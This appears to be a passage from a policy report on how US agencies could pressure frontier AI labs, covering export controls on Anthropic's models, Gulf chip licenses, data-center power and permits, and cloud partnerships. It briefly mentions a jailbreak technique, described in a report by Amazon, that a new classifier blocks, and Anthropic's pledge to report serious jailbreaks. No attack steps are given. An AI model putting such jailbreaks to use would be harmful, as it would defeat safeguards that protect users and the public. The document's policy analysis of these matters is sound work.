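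The deemed-export rule has the same difficulty, because it applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access isn't a release if it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares Fable with object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

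One of Commerce's two replies is that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of copying Claude's abilities this way, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that access reveals nothing. Still, distillation is laborious and imperfect, much like recovering source code from object code.

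Rozenshtein suggested the other reply, that Fable's answers could be the controlled item. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Instructions for a cyberattack might fit that definition, and Fable plainly releases its answers to the person who asked. I think this argument could win in court, but it would support a much narrower order than Lutnick's, which restricted the models as a whole. Most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with controlled items.

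So the law fits the model's weights best, dangerous answers less well, and least of all ordinary use of the model, which is what the order stopped.

No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn it. The company dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

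### Why Anthropic negotiated this time

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February within two days of receiving an ultimatum, but in June it spent two and a half weeks working out how to satisfy the Commerce Department.

The main reason is probably that Anthropic had more at stake. The Pentagon agreement had been a tiny part of its business, whereas Fable was its best product for the general public. A lab that loses a customer can look for others, but it can't get an export license from another agency. Moving abroad wouldn't have helped either, because the order covered sending the models out of the country.

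The timing made the order worse for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially for its stock market listing only weeks before, after a funding round in May that valued it at $965 billion. Investors would have had to consider the risk that the government could turn off the company's models again at any time (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

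A lawsuit might not have been slower than negotiating. Judge Lin had suspended the Pentagon measures challenged in her court 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the talks with Commerce took 18 days. But winning would have protected only the models named in the letter. BIS could have sent another letter about the next release, and Anthropic expected to keep releasing models.

Anthropic may also have minded these demands less. A few days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block the release of dangerous models. He disliked the way Commerce had done it, but he didn't object in principle to officials testing Fable, as he did to dropping the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. We therefore can't infer from the June episode how long Anthropic would have held out against a demand it considered wrong.

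The government had reasons to hurry as well. Companies and agencies were using the Mythos models to find holes in their own software, and the order cut them off too. European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to build its own AI (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A long ban would also have made foreign customers wary of every American developer.

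### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic first trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and those requests then go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Lutnick wrote in the withdrawal letter that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He kept the right to reinstate the license requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

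Anthropic's own list was longer:

- The government will get earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help test them.
- Anthropic will quickly report serious jailbreaks and share the fixes so that officials can test those too.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government a "significant" amount of computing power for testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

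Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had been letting the government test its models before release for nearly two years. The computing power and the dedicated teams were more of a concession. None of the published terms concerned who owns or controls Anthropic or required it to give up the two military restrictions it was defending in court.

Commerce also gained cooperation from other developers, who seem to have taken its single letter to Anthropic as a warning. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of vetted partners because the government had asked it to, although it had received no public order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't ideal. At the July hearing, Kessler remarked that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate before a release.

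### Could a license depend on a merger?

Commerce often attaches conditions to export licenses, but they normally concern the item and the people who will receive it, so a condition about who owns the exporter would depart from its usual practice.

In the closest precedent, President Trump agreed in August 2025 to let Nvidia sell a type of AI chip to China if it paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that this was illegal because the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application. The administration collects a later 25 percent version as an import tariff, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) treats the legality of that version as debatable.

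The ban on fees wouldn't cover a required merger, so a company may be in a weaker position to challenge a merger than a fee. The Act shields BIS decisions from the usual kind of court review, but judges can still step in when an agency plainly violates a specific and mandatory prohibition in the statute. Dong thinks the fee ban qualifies. As far as I can tell, the Act contains no similar prohibition on requiring a merger, probably because Congress didn't anticipate that Commerce would try it.

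The company could still make constitutional claims. If the demand looked like punishment for its public statements, it could point to Lin's reasoning in the Pentagon case. It could also argue that the condition had nothing to do with the Act's purpose of keeping useful technology away from foreign militaries, since merging Anthropic with OpenAI would not make Fable any harder to jailbreak.

An official might have a stronger case for a merger if the lab had poor defenses against theft. Suppose its weights were at real risk of reaching a foreign intelligence service, and a larger rival had much better security. Commerce could argue that a takeover by the rival would reduce the risk. But the lab could reply that renting secure servers from the rival would reduce it just as much, and a judge would probably ask why Commerce hadn't accepted that alternative.

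This may all be irrelevant if nobody writes the condition down. A BIS official noted that Nvidia's licenses did not spell out the payment deal, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). The Congressional Research Service explained that the chip companies might not sue over the later version because the government could deny them the licenses if they won. A developer whose best model was switched off would face a similar choice: it could go along with a hint about a merger, or sue over something that officials would deny having said.

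I think the harder obstacle is time. A large merger takes months to negotiate and close, and the June order started to cause trouble for the government within days. Commerce would have to either keep a leading American model off the market for most of a year, or lift the order in exchange for a promise to merge and threaten to reimpose it if the talks failed. The second option is more realistic, and it is roughly what Lutnick did with Anthropic's promises on security. But Anthropic can keep those promises by itself, and it would need to find a partner to keep a promise to merge.

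The June order named the models, so it would probably have still applied to them if another company had bought Anthropic while it was in force. A buyer would want an assurance from Commerce before signing. Lutnick reserved the right to change his mind in both letters that eased the order, and a buyer's lawyers would be unlikely to accept those terms for a deal of around a trillion dollars.

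## Chips and overseas data centers: the Gulf campuses and the US export packages

The June order restricted Anthropic's models, but Commerce has used the same export laws for much longer to control the chips that train and run models. A developer doesn't need an export license for chips in a Texas data center, but someone has to get one if the developer puts the same chips in Abu Dhabi. Commerce can therefore use chip licenses only against the capacity a developer wants overseas, and many of the largest overseas projects are in the Persian Gulf.

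### Which chips need a license

BIS scores each chip by its "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A data center chip that scores 4,800 or more is on the control list. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, and the newer chips that frontier developers now buy for training score much higher.

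Whether an exporter needs a license for a listed chip depends on where it is going and who is buying it. The current destinations come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19:

| Where the chips are going | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A data center in the United States | No |
| Most of Europe, Japan, India | No, unless the buyer's parent company is Chinese |
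| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, but not for US-headquartered companies if the exporter reports the shipment |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Yes, including for US companies |
| China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Yes, with the strictest review |

BIS added the five countries in the third row because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The Gulf states were already covered, as part of a larger group of countries that US export rules single out over missile technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the November rule restored the license requirement for that group after more than a year of legal confusion.

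The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week. It would have required licenses for AI chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies, and barred large US cloud companies from putting more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any other country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. The old rule would have given officials much more leverage over US developers than the new one.

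The new rule does extend BIS's reach to data centers anywhere in the world, which now need a license for their US chips if they provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, described the change as narrowing, but not abandoning, BIS's old position that remote access is not an export. BIS got around that position by attaching the condition to the chips, and it can do the same for any chip it licenses for a campus in the Gulf.

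### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and Emirati governments announced an AI data center campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The developer is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. A week later OpenAI announced it would take part in a 1-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE. G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank would be partners. They planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

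Reuters reported that the preliminary terms would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to US companies. In return, the Emirates promised to pay for data centers in the United States at least as large as the ones at home.

The licenses took longer. In early October, The Wall Street Journal reported that the chip sales had stalled because Lutnick wanted the Emirates to settle their US investments first. Days later, news outlets reported that Commerce had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for US companies' projects in the country. On November 19, 2025, Commerce allowed G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

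At about 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networking, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts. That is about a third of Stargate UAE's first phase and 7 percent of the full gigawatt. The Commerce Department is in effect approving the campus in stages, and it can ask for something at each stage.

Commerce said little in public about the security requirements for G42. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gives a better idea of them, because it describes its terms as similar to those in earlier deals in the region. Operators must control who can enter the buildings or log in remotely, and check who their customers are. BIS monitors compliance.

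If Commerce tried to use these licenses to make OpenAI merge with a rival, it would have to delay the whole campus. G42 would lose its main project, Nvidia would lose the sales, and the Emirates could fairly complain that they had already invested in the United States in return for the chips. The Emirati government would probably object sooner and more loudly than OpenAI would.

Commerce could aim more narrowly by licensing the chips for every operator except OpenAI. Oracle or Microsoft would take the space, and OpenAI would have a good argument that the condition had nothing to do with keeping chips away from China. Losing the lease would also hurt OpenAI less now than in 2025, because drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Emirates during the war with Iran in March 2026, which has made the Gulf look riskier for gigawatt-scale data centers.

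### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received approval for 35,000 chips on the same day as G42 and under the same conditions. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, agreed in November 2025 to develop a 500-megawatt data center with Humain, and in February 2026 Humain said it had invested $3 billion in xAI. Humain is thus a shareholder in the developer it serves, while OpenAI's main involvement in Abu Dhabi is as a user of the campus.

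On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. A third are for QAI, the national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centers that US companies operate in Qatar. By the same arithmetic, those 200,000 chips would need about 400 megawatts.

### How much of OpenAI's capacity is abroad

OpenAI doesn't publish a full list of its planned capacity, but the larger announcements from 2025 and early 2026 allow a rough estimate.

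| Location | Announced size (gigawatts) | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Stargate sites, October 2025) | 8 | No |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | Yes |
| India | up to 1 | No |
| Norway | up to 0.52 | No |
| Argentina | up to 0.5 | No |

About 3 of these 11 gigawatts are abroad, or 27 percent. Only the UAE's gigawatt, 9 percent of the total, needs a US license.

Even 9 percent is probably too high. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had commitments for about 30 gigawatts in all, and one gigawatt is about 3 percent of that. Many of the overseas sites also rested on early agreements that OpenAI could easily drop, and in April 2026 it paused a smaller project in Britain because of energy costs and regulation.

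So if Commerce refused a license, OpenAI would lose 3 to 9 percent of its planned capacity, and it could look for a replacement in a country where it needs no license. Replacing the capacity would be annoying and might take a year or two, but it is hard to imagine a board giving up the company's independence to avoid that. The estimate would change if US sites ran short of electricity and developers had to go abroad for a much larger share of their growth.

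### What Washington has taken in return for licenses

In the history of chip licensing, the case of G42 comes closest to a government using licenses to press for a merger. In 2023 US officials worried that the company could pass American technology to China. G42 concluded that it couldn't keep its supply of US chips while working with both countries, so it sold its holdings in Chinese companies and began to remove Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The deal included security commitments that the US and UAE governments had helped to negotiate.

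Chip access had therefore changed who owned part of a company and who sat on its board. G42 needed American chips, had no equally good supplier, and was also gaining a rich partner. A US developer with sites in Texas is in a much stronger position.

Nvidia's sales to China are the clearest case of the government asking for money. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a license for the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay under the earlier limits. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and the 15 percent deal followed in August, which also covered Nvidia's competitor AMD. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

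Besides the statutory ban on license fees, the deal faces a constitutional objection, because Article I forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because shippers paid according to the value of their cargo, not the services they used. A 15 percent share of sales looks very similar to that charge. The government could answer that the companies agreed to pay, and that chips shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to China were never exported from a state.

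The administration seems to have taken the legal risk seriously, which would explain why it collects its later 25 percent share of sales of the stronger H200 chip as a tariff. The chips have to come to the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can tax the import instead of the export.

These deals show that Washington will trade licenses for things that have little to do with national security. At first they brought in much less than expected, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia also had a reason to accept, since 85 percent of the revenue from a sale is better than none. But a developer that merged to get a license for one overseas site would give up its independence.

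### The American AI Exports Program

Commerce also offers faster licenses as a reward. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told Commerce to promote exports of complete American AI systems, and the department launched the program that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion before Commerce asked for proposals in April 2026.

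Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), companies apply in groups called consortia. Each consortium must offer a "full-stack" package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for particular industries. A US company acts as the "anchor member" and deals with the Commerce Department on behalf of the rest.

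If Commerce designates a package, US officials put it on a menu that they show to foreign governments and companies. The package's member companies may also get introductions to foreign officials, priority in export license reviews, and quicker referrals to federal agencies that lend money or insure projects. None of this is guaranteed, and Commerce can still help companies outside the program.

The department received 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US steps up AI minerals race against China* (2026) reported that a Commerce official told Congress this was nearly three times what the department had expected. On November 16 Commerce announced the first 33 consortia. By then the administration had started to call AI "super intelligence", so the scheme is now the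 American SI Exports Program.

The software company Salesforce has one of the 33 places. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported that its package runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture, with AI agents that can use either Salesforce's models or models from other companies. A frontier lab could supply some of those models, and Salesforce could replace it with another supplier without rebuilding the rest of the package.

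The term "national champions" has caused some confusion. In the April call, it meant foreign companies that Commerce might allow, as an exception, to supply the chips or models for a package sold in their own country. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal used it in November for a planned list of more than two dozen American companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three days after the 33 consortia were announced, that list had not been released. If it includes Anthropic, Commerce will be promoting abroad a company that the Pentagon has labeled a supply-chain risk.

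### Does selling together lead to merging?

Bundling mostly joins companies that do different things. A chip maker, a cloud company and an AI lab can sell one package together and still compete as hard as before with their own rivals, and the number of frontier developers stays the same.

The April terms further loosen the ties between companies. A consortium needs no particular legal structure, and a company can belong to several at once, so OpenAI could supply models to one package with Oracle and to another with Amazon. Commerce doesn't rank the proposals or limit how many it accepts. From November 30, companies can also apply for help with a single foreign deal without offering all five layers.

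American exporters have sold jointly before without merging. The Webb-Pomerene Act has given export associations a partial exemption from antitrust law since 1918. From the 1980s, most US producers of soda ash, a raw material for glass, sold abroad through one such association while competing at home.

One condition does concern ownership. The owner of a model in a package normally has to be at least 51 percent owned and controlled by Americans. Commerce has therefore already made a benefit depend on who owns a developer, which it doesn't usually do with export licenses. It could in principle add a rule favoring developers with a common owner, or accept only one package with a frontier model.

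The export program's benefits are probably too small to push a lab into merging. Winter-Levy and Tawil argued, in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If many of the deals would have happened anyway, a company that left the program would lose little. Faster licenses also would not help a US company that puts its own chips in Singapore or Brazil, because the November rule exempted US-headquartered companies from the license requirement it added there. A lab that Commerce excluded for refusing to merge could still sell its models abroad over the internet, which is how it reaches most of its foreign customers now.

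## Power and permits: federal sites, grid connections and local votes

Chip licenses give Washington little leverage over data centers in the United States. But those data centers need a great deal of electricity, and developers usually need someone's permission to get it.

Electricity is scarce in the places where developers want it. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The increase equals roughly 59 gigawatts of continuous demand, and AI facilities account for about three quarters of that increase. The agency listed slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the limits on growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland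 already far exceed what the grids there can support.

A government that alone decided which data centers got power would have a strong hold over AI developers. In the United States several bodies share the decision:

| What a data center needs | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Land | The owner and the city or county; a federal agency on federal land |
| An air permit for its own generators | A state or county regulator, under rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
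| A connection to the high-voltage grid | The grid operator or utility, under rules that federal and state regulators both claim to set |
| A supply of electricity | The local utility, usually under a state commission |

### SpaceXAI's turbines

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, opened its first Colossus data center in a disused Memphis factory in 2024. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the area's power, agreed that November to provide 150 megawatts. The company wanted more power sooner, so it also ran gas turbines without air permits. It argued that generators on site for less than a year didn't need permits, and local health officials agreed, according to E&E News' *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*.

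For its second site, xAI put the data center, Colossus 2, in Memphis and the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the Southaven turbines would be exempt because they sat on trailers and each would stay less than 12 months (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The company had 18 turbines there that summer and 57 by June 2026 (Route Fifty, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026).

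The first 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts, enough to run about 250,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. They could also emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, half a mile from the nearest homes. Those estimates come from *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups suing the company.

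The EPA published a new turbine rule in January 2026. E&E News read it as a rebuke to SpaceXAI's argument that its turbines needed no permit, while Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) described it as a large reduction in permit obligations. Both readings are probably right. The relief covers turbines that a regulator has permitted as "temporary", or that meet a definition of "mobile" that the EPA had not yet written, and the Southaven turbines fitted neither description at the time.

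In March 2026 Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. A week earlier, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had told President Trump "We want to be on your team" at a White House event where technology companies promised to pay for their own power, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

The permit did not cover the turbines already running. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private groups take polluters to court. It asked the court to stop the unpermitted turbines and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

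In June the Justice Department took SpaceXAI's side, asking to join the case and end it. It argued that the data center was "critical to the economy" and to the military, and that permits were Mississippi's responsibility (ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*). Mississippi's governor supported the request, as did Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon office that had signed the 2025 agreements with AI developers. The department had not brought a pollution case of its own, and Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* described its claim that it could end someone else's case as novel.

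Judge Debra Brown rejected that claim on October 19. She let the EPA's administrator join the lawsuit but found nothing in the Clean Air Act that allowed the government to end it over the plaintiffs' objection, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department responded by filing a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it does have that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On October 30 Brown also denied SpaceXAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that Mississippi's assurances did not bind her. She has not yet decided what SpaceXAI owes.

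Mississippi has been more accommodating to SpaceXAI, though not entirely. In July the company agreed with the state to remove all of its temporary turbines, which then numbered 69, by 2027 (Nguyen (2026), *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). In early November the regulator said the company could also face $6.1 million in fines over its water permits (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026)). A few days later the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after two days of testimony against it (Ireland (2026), *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

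SpaceXAI can afford the penalties. If Brown counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation for a full year and imposed the maximum penalty, which is unlikely, the total would be about $1.2 billion, less than 2 percent of what SpaceX raised in its stock market listing. An order to switch off the turbines would do more damage, but the permanent plant gets closer to completion while the litigation continues.

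The case shows a way for Washington to press a developer. A company that has run turbines on a doubtful exemption depends on the EPA choosing not to sue it, and an official could set conditions for holding off. However, Brown's rulings make federal protection less valuable, because neighbors can still sue even if the government promises not to.

### Federal land

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers. It covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or have at least $500 million committed to them, and any others that certain cabinet secretaries choose. It directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land, and the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants or tax incentives. Officials can't use the size thresholds to favor one lab over another, because every frontier developer's main campuses easily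 meet them, but loans and grants leave more room for favoritism.

A day later the Energy Department named four of its own sites for AI data centers: the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Progress since then has been uneven:

- **Savannah River:** In July 2026 the department chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease for a data center with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).
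- **Paducah:** The department announced a campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant the same month. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, put its cost at $100 billion, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) expected 600 permanent jobs.
- **Oak Ridge:** The department is not accepting the proposals it asked for, and has moved its attention to Kentucky and Ohio (Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).

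In Ohio, which was not on the original list, SoftBank's SB Energy plans a campus of up to 10 gigawatts beside another former enrichment plant.

Amentum and SB Energy build and run facilities that others use. To influence a lab at one of these sites, the Energy Department would normally have to go through Amentum or SB Energy.

The law gives the department fairly wide discretion as a property owner. A 1993 statute on leasing property at nuclear sites that it is closing or reconfiguring lets the energy secretary set whatever terms he thinks will promote national security or the public interest. That authority is much broader than Commerce's over export licenses. President Biden's January 2025 order on federal data center sites, which Trump revoked, shows how far such terms might go. It would have required developers to assess the national security implications of models they built on the sites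 and to buy some American-made chips, but not to change owners.

### Connecting to the grid

Most developers would rather buy power from the grid than build their own plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the interstate grid, while the states regulate retail sales and approve power plants. Very large customers that connect directly to high-voltage lines are not clearly under federal or state authority.

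In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take charge of connecting customers larger than 20 megawatts to the grid, with a faster process for those that brought their own generation or agreed to cut their use on request.

On June 18, 2026, FERC decided not to go that far and instead ordered the regional grid operators to justify their rules or change them. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that this fell short of what the administration wanted. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators didn't find them, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

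In October FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states between Illinois and the Atlantic, an area that includes Northern Virginia. PJM wanted to be able to reduce supply to large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

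That decision makes it harder to use grid access to reward a merger. The Federal Power Act prohibits undue preferences among customers. PJM at least had an engineering reason for treating customers differently, since those without new generation put more strain on the system. A rule that moved developers up the queue because they shared an owner would have no such justification, and FERC would probably have to reject it.

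The grid operators filed new proposals in November, which need FERC's approval. PJM proposed to study new customers and new power plants together in one year-long review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, expected customers who can reduce their use on request to get power first. Any developer can offer to do that without merging, and it may suit AI training particularly well, because a company can pause a training run more easily than a service its customers are using.

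### Forty-one local votes

Local opposition has become a more immediate problem for developers than federal rules. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), which attributed the results to anger over utility bills and pollution.

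Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Piqua and three other towns banned data centers outright, and Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A 25-megawatt site could run about 12,500 chips, far too few for a frontier training run. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary statewide ban on new data centers.

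So far, local votes have closed only individual towns to data centers, and the US has more than 3,000 counties. State governments could restrict construction much more widely. Texas, where OpenAI has its largest campus, elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). If several large states stopped new construction, developers would have to look for sites abroad or on federal land.

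Federal land would then be worth much more, because local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own property. It is less clear how far this exemption protects a private tenant, and state air rules would still apply.

### Could Washington favor developers who combine?

The Energy Department could make the most plausible offer. It could lease two labs a 2-gigawatt federal site, with the environmental review already finished, if they agreed to run one training project there together. The leasing law would probably allow this. The consolidation would be limited, since the labs would pool computing power without merging.

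But the labs could refuse and build elsewhere. A 2-gigawatt site would add only about 7 percent to the capacity OpenAI had commitments for by October 2025. If OpenAI split the site equally with a competitor, it would gain half as much and have to share its methods with that competitor. A smaller lab badly short of power might well accept.

The Tennessee Valley Authority is another possibility, because the president appoints its board and the board has to approve very large new customers. It serves most of Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states. When the authority doesn't supply enough power, a developer in the region can put turbines across a state line, as SpaceXAI has done.

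Washington could also use the Defense Production Act to move a joint project's orders for turbines and transformers ahead of everyone else's. Manufacturers have backlogs of several years, so this might be worth more to a lab than land. It would delay other developers but not stop them, and they would have good reason to sue if the government gave the project priority only because two companies had agreed to combine.

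The administration has meanwhile been giving away some of the control it would need to press developers to merge. The EPA decided to leave standards for AI data centers to the states instead of setting national ones, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities*. It has also proposed letting states decide whether the public gets a say on certain air permits (Rives, 2026, *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*). Both changes make it easier to build and leave federal officials with fewer approvals to withhold.

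A severe power shortage could still reduce the number of independent developers, whether or not the federal government encouraged it. But a lab that ran short would be more likely to turn to a cloud company with sites already connected to the grid than to a rival lab, which would probably be short of power too.

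## Cloud partnerships: how OpenAI and Anthropic depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers. The three biggest, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, also own stakes in one or both labs. All three sell cloud services to the federal government and have recently faced federal antitrust scrutiny. An official who can't get a lab to do something might therefore pressure its cloud provider.

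### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and for years was its only cloud provider. In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new capacity. Later that year, it gave up that right in an agreement that let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit business, and OpenAI said it would spend $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

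The current terms date from April 27, 2026. Microsoft (2026) listed these:

- OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. They still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to.
- Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but its license is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft has stopped paying a share to OpenAI.

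The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, a term the two companies had defined only loosely.

In its filing for the year to June 2026, Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at about 25 percent. It had paid in $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion. At the company's November valuation, a quarter of OpenAI would be worth more than $300 billion.

Microsoft also received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI that year, twice what it had invested since 2019. The following quarter it received $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11 percent of its total revenue, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. At that rate Microsoft would receive $40 billion a year from OpenAI, about four-fifths of OpenAI's own annualized revenue. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, thought the concentration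 looked unhealthy for Microsoft.

The April summary doesn't cover a change of control. If Microsoft's license survives a sale, any company that merged with OpenAI would have to let Microsoft keep using OpenAI's technology until 2032. Google might find that hard to accept. Microsoft's quarter of the shares isn't enough to veto a merger, but a buyer would probably have to negotiate with Microsoft anyway.

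### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic had to disclose more when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, came with 33 exhibits, some of which set out its arrangements with suppliers.

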